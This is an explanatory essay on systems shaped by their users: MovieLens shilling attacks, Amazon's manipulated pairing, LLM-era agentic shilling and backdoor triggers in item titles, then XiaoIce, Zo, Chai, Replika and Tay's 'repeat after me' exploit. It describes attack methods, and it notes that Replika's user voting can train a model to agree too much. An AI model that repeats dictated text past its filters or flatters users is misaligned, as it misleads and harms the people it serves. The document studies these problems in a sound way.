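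A more ambitious experiment used MovieLens, the Minnesota group's film recommendation site, which by 1999 had over three million ratings from more than 80,000 users. For *Combining Collaborative Filtering with Personal Agents for Better Recommendations* (1999), Good, Schafer and colleagues picked 50 people at random from those who had rated more than 120 films, and built 23 bots for each. Nineteen bots gave a 5 to every film in one genre and a 3 to everything else. The other four learned from the person's ratings and from facts about the films, such as the cast.

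The researchers then predicted ratings they had held back. Predictions based only on the opinions of the other people in the group were off by an average of 0.94 points on the five-point scale, and 17% of films had too few ratings for any prediction. Predictions based only on the user's own 23 bots were off by an average of 0.83 points. Combining people and bots reduced the error very slightly further, a statistically significant difference that few users would notice.

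The bots did well partly because 50 people with varied tastes make a very small community. Good and colleagues mention that MovieLens communities with thousands of users typically had errors of 0.71 to 0.73. So filterbots seem most useful as substitutes for missing people, when a community is new or few people have rated an item.

### How false profiles work

The formula doesn't check whether a rater is a real person or rates honestly. Resnick and colleagues argued that users had a reason to be honest, since false ratings would spoil the predictions they received. That reason applies to someone who wants recommendations, but not to a film distributor who opens an account only to promote a film.

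Cobot had a separate model for each user, so a troll could damage only their own model. Collaborative filtering lacks this protection because it bases each prediction on other people's ratings. In a "shilling" attack, someone creates accounts that rate many ordinary items plausibly, so that the system selects them as neighbours of real users. The accounts then give the target item the highest rating to promote it, or the lowest to bury it.

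In the earlier example, Ivo's prediction for the new film was 2. Suppose the distributor opens an account whose ratings average 3, rates the four older films as Ivo did, and gives the new film a 5. Ivo's prediction rises to 3.0, and a second such account raises it to 3.5. The distributor doesn't need to know anything about Ivo if its accounts' ratings resemble those of enough users.

Lam and Riedl measured the effect of false profiles on a copy of MovieLens data with 999,799 ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users. They added 25, 50 or 100 profiles that promoted or attacked 22 chosen films. One kind of profile gave the other films random ratings around the site's overall average. The other kind centred its ratings on each film's own average, which sites such as MovieLens publish.

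Lam and Riedl tested two algorithms. The user-based one resembles the formula above. The item-based one finds films with ratings similar to those of the film in question, then predicts a weighted average of the user's own ratings of those films. The table gives the results for 100 false profiles. The top-40 columns show how many of the 22 target films appeared, on average, in a user's first 40 recommendations. These figures were calculated from the percentage changes that Lam and Riedl report.

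| Attack | User-based: change in predicted rating | User-based: targets in top 40 (0.6 before) | Item-based: change in predicted rating | Item-based: targets in top 40 (0.2 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote, random profiles | +0.83 | 10.0 | +0.07 | 0.8 |
| Promote, film averages | +1.30 | 11.5 | +0.47 | 0.5 |
| Bury, random profiles | −0.76 | 0.4 | +0.09 | 1.0 |
| Bury, film averages | −0.96 | 0.1 | −0.36 | 0.1 |

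False profiles were far less effective at promoting films under the item-based algorithm, probably because a false profile can't add its own rating of 5 to anyone's prediction. It can only change which films look similar, and the prediction still comes from the user's own ratings. Random profiles meant to make films appear less often had the opposite effect, which the researchers couldn't fully explain.

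The false profiles were much more effective against the user-based algorithm when the attacker knew each film's average rating. Twenty-five profiles built with this knowledge raised predictions by 1.03 points, a larger increase than 100 random profiles produced. A site that publishes these averages therefore helps attackers as well as honest users.

The 100 false profiles equaled only 1.3% of the number of real users, but they supplied about a quarter of all ratings because each rated all 3,404 films, while the average real user had rated 134. Lam and Riedl did not try to hide the attack, and they point out that an operator could spot accounts with so many ratings. Still, the 25 better-informed profiles supplied less than 8% of the ratings and put about eight of the 22 targets in the average user's top 40.

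None of the attacks raised the average error by more than 0.023 points, so an operator who watched only overall accuracy could easily have missed them. Under the user-based algorithm, films with few ratings were the easiest to push into the top 40. This is a problem because new films have few ratings and their sellers have the most to gain. A longtime MovieLens user was convinced that people were shilling new films, but Lam and Riedl searched the ratings and found no evidence of it.

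### Amazon's unwanted pairing

In December 2002, somebody manipulated Amazon's recommendations so that the page for *Six Steps to Spiritual Revival*, by the televangelist Pat Robertson, listed a sex manual among the items that the same customers had shopped for. Neowin's *Amazon gets naughty!*, a copy of a CNET news story, quotes an Amazon spokeswoman as saying that the company had investigated and that the pairing did not come from hundreds of customers visiting both items. Amazon removed the link the same day. According to Christianity Today's *Seeking not to offend, Bush's holiday season doesn't leave anyone out*, pranksters then moved on to another recommendation feature on the page.

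Neither report gives the number of people or accounts involved. The list was built from browsing and purchases, so the pranksters may have needed only to visit both pages repeatedly. An item-based method offers little protection here, because a false profile can change the link between two items, and the site displays that link directly.

A strange recommendation doesn't prove tampering, though. According to Christianity Today, Amazon itself told visitors to the same page that customers who wear clothes also shop for clean underwear.

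### Defences and the honest users they hurt

Operators can try to find and remove suspicious profiles. A limit on the number of ratings would have caught every false account in Lam and Riedl's study, but also film critics, obsessive fans and the group's own filterbots, which rate everything too. Removing people who disagree with the majority would be worse. It would exclude honest users with rare tastes, much as the filters that Fleisig and colleagues tested removed sincere dissenters. It would also miss the false profiles that stayed close to each film's average.

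A gentler approach is to limit how much an account can influence other people. Lam and Riedl's user-based algorithm multiplied each weight by *n*/50 when two people had fewer than 50 films in common, where *n* is the number in common. This gives little influence to accounts that rate only a handful of films, which is why the researchers had their false profiles rate everything. But it also weakens honest matches between people who have rated few films or who watch obscure ones. Hana had only four films in common with Eli, so their correlation of 1 would shrink to 0.08.

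Trust scores rate the people who give ratings. For example, an operator might give more weight to people whose ratings have helped predict other people's ratings well. Someone with unusual tastes would rarely earn a high score, even if they were the ideal neighbour for the few people who share those tastes. Fake accounts that agree with each other could also raise each other's scores, unless the operator counted only agreement with people known to be genuine.

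Making ratings harder to submit would hinder large attacks. Lam and Riedl mention CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be hard for programs to solve, and a shop could count ratings only from people who bought the product. But the GroupLens trial suggests that these barriers would also put off honest users, since many people in the trial didn't rate articles even when it took a single keystroke. Identity checks would also discourage people who value privacy, for whom GroupLens had allowed pseudonyms.

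For new items, Lam and Riedl suggest collecting the first ratings from professional critics, trusted volunteers or filterbots. This makes it harder for a few false accounts to dominate, but it gives those first raters unusual power. If the critics dislike a film, for example, the people who would have enjoyed it may never find it.

### Recommenders in 2025 and 2026

Modern recommenders have mostly moved beyond simple neighbour formulas. Many use matrix factorisation, which describes each person and item with a short list of learned numbers. Community Notes adapted this method to find agreement across opposing groups. Modern recommenders still learn from what users do, so fake profiles can still distort their recommendations. Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion*, used a generative model to create fake users who strongly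 promoted an item while behaving realistically. They argue that earlier research underestimated the threat because most attacks it studied achieved only one of these aims.

AI agents can also coordinate the accounts. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026), a central program directed a group of agents that changed roles during the attack. With the same budget, this attack promoted items better than strong earlier attacks and weakened the detectors the researchers tested. It also did less damage to the quality of other recommendations, which would make it harder to notice from overall accuracy, a weakness of that measure that Lam and Riedl had pointed out 22 years earlier.

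Language models have improved the defences too. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) first screens users with quick checks on their behaviour, then has a language model judge whether a suspicious user's choices make sense given the items' titles and descriptions. The method worked well against six kinds of attack and against kinds it hadn't encountered. But an honest account can look incoherent, for instance when a parent and a small child share it. One response is to reduce an account's influence rather than delete it. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes LoRec, which does this during training, using a language model's estimate of how likely each user is to be a fraud.

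Recommenders built on language models have an additional weakness, because they often read the text that sellers write. Wang and colleagues, who reviewed over 200 studies, consider them especially vulnerable to small malicious changes in item descriptions, which require no false accounts. *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (2025) showed that trigger words in item titles in the training data could manipulate such a system, and that a language model trained to scan for abnormal text was an effective defence. Protecting the text doesn't remove the older threat of false interaction histories. *AlignPoison* (2026) presents an attack that uses only such histories, aimed at recommenders that generate the code of the next item much as a chatbot generates the next word.

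It is hard to tell from these studies whether attackers or defenders are ahead. Wang and colleagues describe the field's evaluation methods as fragmented, so a detector that does well in one study may never have been tested against the attack that does well in another. Experiments on stored ratings also leave out evidence a real shop would have, such as payment records, and researchers rarely count how many unusual but honest customers would have their ratings suppressed by a defence.

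## XiaoIce: a companion chatbot that reuses its users' conversations

XiaoIce, a chatbot that Microsoft launched in China in May 2014, also used data from some users to respond to others, but it reused their conversations rather than their ratings. A line from one person's chat could be sent to a stranger as a reply. Its designers wanted people to form long-term emotional attachments to it, and on the messaging app WeChat they gave it the persona of an 18-year-old girl. Within 72 hours of the launch, it was in 1.5 million group chats. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports 660 million "active users" in five countries by July 2018, but uses this term for everyone who had subscribed.

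### From an old conversation to a new reply

XiaoIce's main resource was a database of messages paired with replies. The designers began with exchanges from social networks, public forums and news comments. After launch, they added XiaoIce's conversations with users, which came to more than 30 billion pairs by May 2018. Around that time, 70% of XiaoIce's replies came from its own past conversations.

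Software labelled each pair's topic and emotional tone before it entered the database. The designers kept only pairs whose replies were empathetic and suited XiaoIce's persona. They removed pairs with personal details, inappropriate content or spelling mistakes, then indexed the rest for searching.

Suppose a user writes, "I did not pass the exam." XiaoIce produced a reply in five steps:

1. It rewrote the message so that it made sense on its own, for instance by replacing "him" with a name from earlier in the chat.
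2. It estimated the user's mood, intent and opinion, and looked up a stored profile with details such as age and interests. A set of rules then specified the tone of a suitable reply.
3. It searched the database for similar messages and retrieved up to 400 of the replies that had followed them.
4. It added candidates from two other sources. A neural network trained on the database wrote up to 20, and another search found up to 400 sentences from public lectures and news articles.
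5. A ranking model scored all the candidates, and XiaoIce picked one at random from those above a fixed score. If there were none, it used a line that the designers had written in advance.

The ranking model scored each candidate on how well it fitted the message, the conversation so far and the persona. For a stored pair, it also compared the old message with the new one. It learned from 50,000 dialogues in which people had labelled replies from 0 to 2. A 0 meant the reply would probably end the conversation, a 1 meant it would keep the conversation going, and a 2 meant it would delight the user and drive the conversation forward. In the exam example, encouraging the user to try again earned a 1, and joking that they could at least stop wondering whether they would pass earned a 2.

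In a comparison on about 4,000 dialogues, judges gave the top label to 22% of replies from the database alone, 6% of those from the neural network alone and 32% of those from a system that used both. Adding the network improved the replies, but on its own it did much worse than the database of people's recorded conversations.

Zhou and colleagues don't specify whether the reused lines came mostly from XiaoIce or from its users. Reusing XiaoIce's own lines would largely mean recycling replies that had already passed its filters, while reusing users' lines could spread one person's phrasing to millions of others. Common replies had an advantage in either case, because they could fill more of the 400 places.

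### How users' reactions shaped it

A stored conversation doesn't show whether the user enjoyed it. For ordinary text replies, the ranking model relied on the labellers' guesses about what would keep people talking. For comments on photos, the designers used implicit feedback more directly. They rated old comments automatically by how often users had followed them up, and trained the system on 28 million images with rated comments.

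Feedback also affected what XiaoIce talked about. When a user's replies became bland, such as "OK" or "I see", a component called the topic manager could suggest a new subject. It favoured subjects that matched the user's interest profile and that other users had often accepted. It could therefore still choose a minority interest if the profile was good enough.

Zhou and colleagues describe conversation in reinforcement learning terms, with its length as the reward, but leave training the whole system jointly this way to future work. In practice, the designers did much of the trial and error themselves, building components and running A/B tests to see whether people talked longer or more people used XiaoIce. They also added 230 "skills", such as weather reports and counting sheep, and could retire those that few people used. XiaoIce's users therefore influenced many decisions, but only indirectly,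 whereas a Cobot user could change their own model by typing "punish".

### Measuring success by conversation length

The designers' main measure was conversation-turns per session (CPS). A user's message and XiaoIce's reply together count as one turn. They averaged CPS over millions of users, usually over one to six months.

They chose this long period because it is easy to lengthen a single conversation without improving it. A chatbot that keeps asking "what do you mean?" may get a few more answers, but people will be less keen to come back. A useful skill, such as giving a weather report in one turn, shortens the session but may lead people to trust the chatbot more and return more often.

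Averaging over a longer period only partly solves this problem. People who leave have no more sessions to count, so the average may not reflect their dissatisfaction. For example, suppose 100 people each use a chatbot once a day. Fifty want company and stay for 40 turns, while the other fifty want quick answers and stay for 6. The average is 23 turns. If a chattier version drives away half of the people who want quick answers, the average rises to almost 29, even though a quarter of all users have left and nobody is talking longer.

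XiaoIce's designers also tracked the number of active users, which could reveal such a loss. But a count of subscribers would still include people who had stopped talking to XiaoIce without unsubscribing.

Data from Zo, a North American chatbot that Microsoft built with XiaoIce's technology, show how much CPS can leave out. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024) examines the complete chat logs of 2,000 Zo users. Judges read each log and assigned the user a main motive.

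| Main motive | Average exchanges per session | Average number of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Games and other skills | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| Non-sexual abuse | 12.3 | 4.6 |
| Conversation | 17.7 | 4.0 |
| Companionship | 18.5 | 8.8 |
| Trolling | 18.9 | 4.7 |
| Testing the chatbot | 21.1 | 3.4 |
| Sexual or romantic chat | 24.1 | 5.1 |

Trolls had slightly longer sessions than people who wanted a companion. Judged by session length alone, a change that attracted more trolls would look as good as one that helped people who wanted a companion. The number of sessions separates the two groups better, since those who wanted a companion came back almost twice as often. Brinkman and Grudin also found that the people with the longest sessions tended to have fewer of them. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that designing for long conversations may not make users return more often.

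### What the tests found

Zhou and colleagues report four A/B tests of XiaoIce's conversation system:

| Addition | Effect on CPS | Other result |
|---|---|---|
| Topic manager | +0.5 over one month | none reported |
| Neural network and sentence search | +0.5 over two weeks | 20% and 10% wider choice of acceptable replies |
| Image comments | doubled in conversations with images | none reported |
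| Empathy module | no significant change | active users on Weibo rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months |

The gains of half a turn were small compared with XiaoIce's overall average of 23 turns. They may still have been real, since a test on so many users can detect small effects, but the paper gives no margins of error. The much larger gain from image comments is less surprising given that the designers had trained that component on comments that people tended to answer, and then tested whether people kept answering.

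The empathy module handles the first two steps of the reply process, interpreting the message and setting the tone of the reply. Its result is the most interesting because a team that looked only at CPS would have concluded that the module did nothing. However, the tenfold rise on Weibo, a Chinese social network, only compares figures from before and after the module was added. Zhou and colleagues give no matching figure for users without the module, so publicity or a change on Weibo could explain some of the growth.

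### What an average of 23 turns means

The first version of XiaoIce averaged 5 conversation turns per session. The average rose to 19 by August 2015 and 23 by August 2016, and was still 23 in July 2018. Zhou and colleagues compare this with 9 turns for conversations between people in their own study, 14.6 for the best chatbots in an Amazon competition, and 1 to 3 for digital assistants.

These comparisons show that many people were willing to talk to XiaoIce for a while, but not that it was better company than a person. A chat between friends may be short because one of them has to go to work, or because they've settled what they wanted to discuss. Amazon's chatbots worked by voice, and people use digital assistants mainly for quick tasks.

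A few extremely long sessions could also have raised the average. XiaoIce's longest text conversation in China lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and had 7,151 turns, about as many as 310 average sessions combined. Reporting the median as well would have helped, because one very long conversation barely affects it.

XiaoIce's steady average of 23 conversation turns per session between 2016 and 2018 is hard to interpret. The number of users rose from 150 million to 660 million, and XiaoIce gained many skills meant to finish tasks quickly. The designers credit better conversation with keeping the average up despite these skills. They may be right, but newer users may also have wanted different things than early users did. Separate averages for users who joined each year would have helped distinguish these explanations.

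The designers worried that long sessions might lead people to become addicted or isolate themselves, so they introduced a 30-minute limit to force breaks. They were right to add it, even though it worked directly against CPS, their main measure of success. The decision shows that they didn't fully trust CPS either.

### "Desired" users and filtered replies

To choose a persona for the Chinese version of XiaoIce on WeChat, the designers collected conversations from millions of users and labelled each user as having a "desired" persona or not. Swearing, bullying or inappropriate requests counted against a person. Most of the "desired" users turned out to be young women, so the designers made XiaoIce an 18-year-old girl who was reliable, sympathetic, affectionate and funny.

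This is a form of gating, because the people with the "desired" label had more influence on the character that everyone met. The paper doesn't report how many people failed the test, or whether their conversations still entered the database. It also doesn't compare the "desired" group with WeChat's users as a whole. If most people in the sample were young women to begin with, the finding would be weak evidence of who was polite.

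A language test can also misclassify what people say. On LambdaMOO, "zap" was a greeting from some players and an insult from others, and a filter could classify friends who swear at each other affectionately as bullies. Such people might have preferred a ruder XiaoIce, but the persona filter made their style less likely to appear in any of its replies, including replies to others who shared that style.

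The filters still mattered because XiaoIce reused conversations, so an offensive exchange that slipped through could reach other people. Zhou and colleagues describe no limit on how many pairs one person could add to the database, so a group of trolls could have tried to flood it with similar exchanges, much as attackers use false profiles to flood a recommender with ratings.

Zo's team faced a simpler coordinated attack, in which more than 900 people, organised through the message boards 4chan and 8chan, sent Zo almost 200,000 messages over six days. Staff noticed the attack when the word "Tay", the name of an earlier American chatbot that Microsoft had shut down within a day, suddenly became common. They blocked new lines of attack as they appeared. Zo's replies came mainly from an index of forum conversations, so the attackers were trying to provoke offensive replies rather than teach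 Zo new ones.

The defence took a lot of work and was imprecise. Zo's list of trigger words and phrases grew to more than 100,000 entries, and words such as "shoot" and "weed" needed extra checks because they also have innocent uses. Brinkman and Grudin found that people who wanted sexual conversation or were simply raging triggered more blocks than trolls did, because trolls worked hard to avoid being blocked.

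### The removal from QQ

In March 2017, the Chinese company Tencent introduced two chatbots on its messaging app QQ, as the BBC reported in *Chinese chatbots shut down after anti-government posts*. One was XiaoIce, which news reports call XiaoBing or Little Bing. The other was BabyQ, which Tencent had developed with the Beijing company Turing Robot. Tencent removed both that summer, and Chinese media first reported the removal on 30 July, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database.

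By then, users had shared screenshots of politically awkward replies. BabyQ had apparently answered "no" when someone asked whether it loved the Communist Party. XiaoIce had apparently said that its "China dream", a slogan of President Xi Jinping, was to go to America.

Tencent confirmed that it had suspended the chatbots. In a statement quoted in Radio Free Asia's *China's Tencent Takes Down Chatbot After it Criticizes the Ruling Party*, it attributed the services to outside companies and promised to restore them "after improvements", without mentioning politics.

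The evidence for the replies themselves is weaker and consists mostly of screenshots. Radio Free Asia also attributes the remark about America to BabyQ rather than XiaoIce. The evidence for BabyQ's answer about the party is somewhat better. According to Time's *Chinese Firm Reins in Rogue Chatbots After Unpatriotic Chatter*, a test version on Turing Robot's website gave the same answer after the removal. But when Reuters tried it that Friday, it offered to change the subject, according to SBS's *Chinese chatbots pulled after going rogue*.

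It is not known who made the decision. Liu wrote in *My China Dream is moving to the United States* that it was unclear whether Tencent had censored itself or obeyed a government order. Radio Free Asia mentions online claims that internet police had called in BabyQ's programmers, but does not confirm them. The timing makes politics the most likely reason for the removal, but doesn't show whether an official asked for it.

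The origin of the replies is also uncertain. Zhang Jinjun, an internet entrepreneur, told Radio Free Asia that the chatbot might have picked up its views from people it had talked to, or from data outside the government's controls. This is plausible for XiaoIce. Its neural network joined the main chat system only in the August 2017 version, after the removal, so the remark about America was probably a line that somebody had once written. But that person could have been a forum user who had never talked to XiaoIce. The remark could also have been a joke, or the screenshot could have been fake.

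If the remark was genuine, some users enjoyed it enough to share it. A system that measured only conversation length might have scored the remark as a success. But Tencent controlled access to QQ's more than 800 million users, and the Chinese state could punish Tencent, so neither needed the approval of XiaoIce's users to have it removed. The removal also took the chatbot away from people who had never discussed politics with it.

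Another story in the AI Incident Database reports that XiaoIce's designers had already reprogrammed it in April 2017 to avoid talking about Donald Trump. XiaoIce may later have returned to QQ, since Zhou and colleagues list the app among its platforms, but they don't discuss its removal.

### Chai and Replika

Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, trained a reward model directly on users' behaviour. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team labelled replies without asking anyone to judge them. In one version, a reply was good if the user sent at least two more messages after it. In a conversation with ten replies, the first eight would count as good and the last two as bad, even if the user left for a reason unrelated to the chatbot.

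Another version treated a reply as bad if the user pressed a button to get a different one. A combined version counted a reply as good only if the user continued the conversation and did not press the button. For each new message, the chatbot wrote four possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted score. The scores affected only this choice and did not change the chatbot itself.

The researchers tested all three versions for 30 days on separate groups of new users and compared them with a chatbot that had no reward model.

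| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The changes are relative, so if 10 users in 100 would normally be active on day 30, an increase of 30% would raise that to 13. The margins of error for the last column were about 4.5 percentage points.

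The version with the longest conversations kept the fewest users of the three. The version that avoided replies people rejected barely lengthened conversations but kept about twice as many additional users. This is better evidence than Zo's correlation because Chai assigned people to the versions, and it supports the XiaoIce team's view that conversation length alone isn't enough. But retention is also an imperfect measure, since a person may return every day because the chatbot is helpful or because they can't stop using it.

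Explicit ratings were less useful to Chai. Users gave 84% of rated replies the maximum of four stars. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which was within the margin of error. A model trained to avoid replies with one or two stars lengthened them by 9.8%, because the rare low ratings were more informative than the common high ones.

The Chai reward model was trained on pooled data from all users, with one example for each reply. Someone with a 200-turn conversation could therefore supply twenty times as many examples as someone with a 10-turn one. Irvine and colleagues describe no cap on this influence. Cobot's designers had used separate models to prevent heavy users from dominating in this way.

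Replika, another companion app, used thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from users to fine-tune its language model, according to its undated post *Creating a safe Replika experience*. The company warns that users often approve of replies that agree with them, so the model may learn to agree too much, even with a user who is angry or trying to manipulate it.

Replika's users shared the underlying language model, so one person's votes could in principle have changed how Replika behaved towards others. The post gives reason to consider this a risk, but it reports no experiment showing that some users' votes changed other users' conversations.

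Replika's users also disagreed about romance. The company considered limiting romantic conversations but kept them after users said they helped with loneliness, according to The Decoder. But *Replika AI chatbot is sexually harassing users, including minors, new study claims* (Turney, 2025) describes an analysis of more than 150,000 app reviews that found about 800 complaints of unwanted sexual content. Other users' votes may have caused this, but so could the original training data. The complaints do show why a per-user setting would matter here, since some users found comfort in the kind of conversation that others experienced as harassment.

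### XiaoIce after Microsoft

Microsoft later spun off XiaoIce as a separate company. By May 2023, the new company was demonstrating a social app called Xiaoice Island, according to China Daily's *Top 10 Chinese AIGC enterprises* (2023). In January 2024, its chief executive, Li Di, acknowledged in TMTPost's *Exclusive Interview With Xiaoice CEO Li Di* that users were no longer most interested in chatbots.

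By 2026 larger companies were competing with XiaoIce for users, and the Chinese government was setting stricter limits. In July, Alibaba and ByteDance announced that they would withdraw the custom characters in their main AI assistants on the 15th, when Chinese rules on human-like AI services took effect (Caixin Global, 2026). It is unclear how the rules affected XiaoIce, but its fixed human persona makes it close to the kind of service they cover.

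## Tay: a Twitter chatbot shut down within a day

Microsoft hoped to repeat the success of XiaoIce with a chatbot for the United States, Tay, which it released on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe on 23 March 2016. Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets in about 16 hours, and Microsoft took it offline after some of them praised Hitler or denied the Holocaust. People apparently dictated most of its worst tweets word for word. There is little evidence that Tay learned anything from its users, although it has become the standard example of a machine that picked up bigotry from them.

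### What Microsoft had promised

Tay had the persona of a 19-year-old American girl and was aimed at Americans aged 18 to 24. Kati London, the Microsoft researcher who led its development, told BuzzFeed News that it was "really designed to be entertainment", though Microsoft also hoped to use what it learned in other products. Tay's style came partly from public data and partly from the work of improvisational comedians.

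According to *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), a blog post by Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, the developers had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. They then chose Twitter so that far more people would talk to Tay. A BuzzFeed News reporter who tried Tay for a week before the launch found it did badly in group games because it struggled to work out who was speaking to whom. This suggested it might also struggle on Twitter, where strangers can join any conversation.

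According to Tay's official website, quoted in Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016), "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", which would make the experience more personal. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would record conversations to tailor its speech to specific people. These descriptions suggest a per-user model like Cobot's, or at least stored notes about each user. If Tay had learned only this way, a troll could have spoiled only their own conversations.

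For the popular story to be true, Tay must have had a shared store of language that one person could add to and that supplied replies to everyone else. XiaoIce had such a store, and Neff and Nagy (2016) report in *Talking to Bots* that Microsoft based Tay on XiaoIce's technology. So Tay plausibly had one too. But Microsoft never published Tay's design, and when BuzzFeed News asked how Tay improved, London would only call it "part of the special sauce".

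### From launch to accidental return

On the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed part of the launch day from tweets and from threads on /pol/. This is a board on the website 4chan whose users enjoy provoking mainstream targets. The times below come from Thomas, who doesn't give a time zone, so the intervals between them are more useful than the times themselves.

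| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23 March, morning | Tay posts its first tweet, "hellooooooo world!!!" with a globe for the "o" |
| 11:00 | The first thread about Tay appears on /pol/ |
| About 16:50 | A Twitter user discovers that Tay responds to "repeat after me" |
| 16:55 | Someone posts instructions on /pol/, with an example |
| About 16 hours after the first tweet | Tay signs off, saying it needs sleep, and Microsoft takes it offline |
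| 25 March | Microsoft apologises |
| 30 March | Microsoft switches Tay on by accident, then off again |

Users of /pol/ therefore trolled Tay for nearly six hours before they had the command. Thomas describes this early trolling as enthusiastic but essentially random, and argues that it amused the trolls without poisoning Tay. After 16:55, anyone could follow the instructions. Groups on another message board, 8chan, also took part, according to BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*, and other people joined in once they noticed that it worked.

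Tay posted an average of 100 tweets a minute, and Microsoft soon began deleting the worst of them. Neff and Nagy report that the account had about 93,000 tweets at the end of April, some 3,000 fewer than were reported the day after the launch. Deletions may explain the difference, but both figures are rounded. Nobody has published a count of the offensive tweets.

Microsoft's explanation changed over the next two days. It first connected the bad replies with Tay's learning, in a statement carried by Fortune (2016). In another statement, quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016), it blamed a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". In his apology, Lee then referred to a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. He took full responsibility for not foreseeing this, but didn't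 say what the vulnerability was. The word "vulnerability" suggests one faulty feature more than gradual learning, though Tay could have had both problems.

Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online on 30 March during testing. Tay posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck tweeting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to about 200,000 followers. These tweets contained Tay's own username, so it was probably replying to itself.

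### Three ways a user could affect a tweet

The simplest way for a user to make a chatbot say something is to tell it to repeat the words, which doesn't change its later replies. A user can also trigger a rule that the developers wrote in advance, such as a canned answer on a sensitive subject. Or the chatbot can absorb a user's language and reuse it later with other people. Only this last process would mean that Tay had learned from its community.

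The surviving examples fit these explanations to different degrees:

| What Tay posted | What came before it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Many of the worst racist statements | "Repeat after me" and the text | Dictation |
| Safe answers about Eric Garner, whom New York police killed in 2014 | A mention of the subject | Prepared rule |
| A caption on a photo of Hitler | A user sent the photo | Prepared photo game |
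| "You are too fast, please take a rest" | Probably its own tweets | Prepared rule |
| A claim that Hitler invented atheism | An ordinary question about the comedian Ricky Gervais | Unknown |
| "It was made up", about the Holocaust | A question about whether it happened | Unknown |
| A sexually violent remark about Taylor Swift | Mild teasing from a reporter | Unknown |

There is strong evidence that users dictated most of Tay's offensive tweets. In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), the security specialist Davi Ottenheimer describes the usual pattern. A user typed "repeat after me", Tay agreed, the user typed something offensive, and Tay posted it. The user then took a screenshot of only the last step, so that Tay seemed to have come up with the remark. Ottenheimer went through tens of thousands of tweets and found that the objectionable ones were "almost always" dictated.

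The Verge also searched through the tweets but concluded only that "many" of the nastiest were copies, in an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Neither published a count. Ottenheimer also describes the examples posted online as a non-random sample, so putting a percentage on "almost always" would be a mistake.

In one exchange that BuzzFeed News reproduced, a user tried to provoke Tay into an antisemitic remark, and Tay declined to comment on such issues. The same user then succeeded by using "repeat after me". So Tay had some protection against making such remarks itself, but the protection apparently didn't cover text it was repeating. This is only one exchange, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Tay had become antisemitic by then.

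### Was the command a leftover?

Thomas argued that "repeat after me" was a rule from early in Tay's development, when only engineers were talking to it, and that Microsoft should have removed it before the launch. To him, it seemed too much like an order to be part of a system designed for chat. On this view, poor quality control was the main cause of the disaster.

A reader then told Thomas that chatbots of the 1990s had a similar feature. Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016) follows this up by examining ALICE, a free chatbot whose replies come from rules in a language called AIML. Thomas found rules for "repeat after me" and "repeat this" in an old set of ALICE files, and concluded that Microsoft had probably used ALICE or something like it.

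When Thomas tried the standard version of ALICE, it repeated the text after "repeat this" but answered "repeat after me", the command that worked on Tay, with three dots. In the older files, the reply to "repeat after me" was a request to have a proper conversation and stop playing word games. The comparison shows that chatbots often had rules of this kind, but it doesn't show where Tay's came from.

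The developers may have included the command on purpose rather than left it in by accident. BuzzFeed News calls it a game and lists it among Tay's "playful" functions, along with one that circled a face in a photo and added a message. If it was deliberate, the mistake was letting it bypass the filters. Either way, testers should have caught the problem, since asking a chatbot to repeat something rude is one of the first things users would try.

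Thomas originally also claimed that Tay had added the dictated text to its language system and was reusing it in other conversations, but withdrew the claim after searching for examples and finding none. The lack of examples is fairly weak evidence against the claim, because Microsoft was deleting tweets and Thomas could check only some of those that remained. It is still some evidence, because the people who wanted to show that they had corrupted Tay had a strong reason to publicise such examples.

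### The replies that nobody dictated

In the best-known counterexample, from an otherwise dull conversation, a user asked whether Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Thomas checked the thread and confirmed that "repeat after me" hadn't come before the reply. A later retelling in the AI Incident Database cites the reply as proof that Tay had internalised what trolls taught it.

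But the reply shows only that Tay could produce an offensive sentence without being told what to say. The words could have come from the trolls, or from the public data that Microsoft had used before the launch. Thomas thought the reply looked like an ordinary mistake by a program that joins related words without understanding them. The question already mentioned Gervais and atheism, and a large body of internet text would contain many links between atheism, totalitarianism and Hitler.

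Tay's behaviour before the launch makes this explanation more plausible. During the week BuzzFeed News was testing it, Tay answered "Of course" when the reporter asked if it would kill baby Hitler, and it made a joke about sexting. Tay already talked about Hitler and sex before trolls on Twitter could reach it, so a reply about either one on 23 March is poor evidence of learning.

The remark about Taylor Swift is just as ambiguous. The reporter from MIT Technology Review had only doubted that Tay could summarise a Wikipedia article, since it had failed to say whether it preferred Swift's music to Katy Perry's. This exchange shows that the "coordinated effort" Microsoft blamed can't explain everything. The reporter thought the cause was a training set of nasty tweets. That may be right, but Microsoft had described the training data only as public and anonymised.

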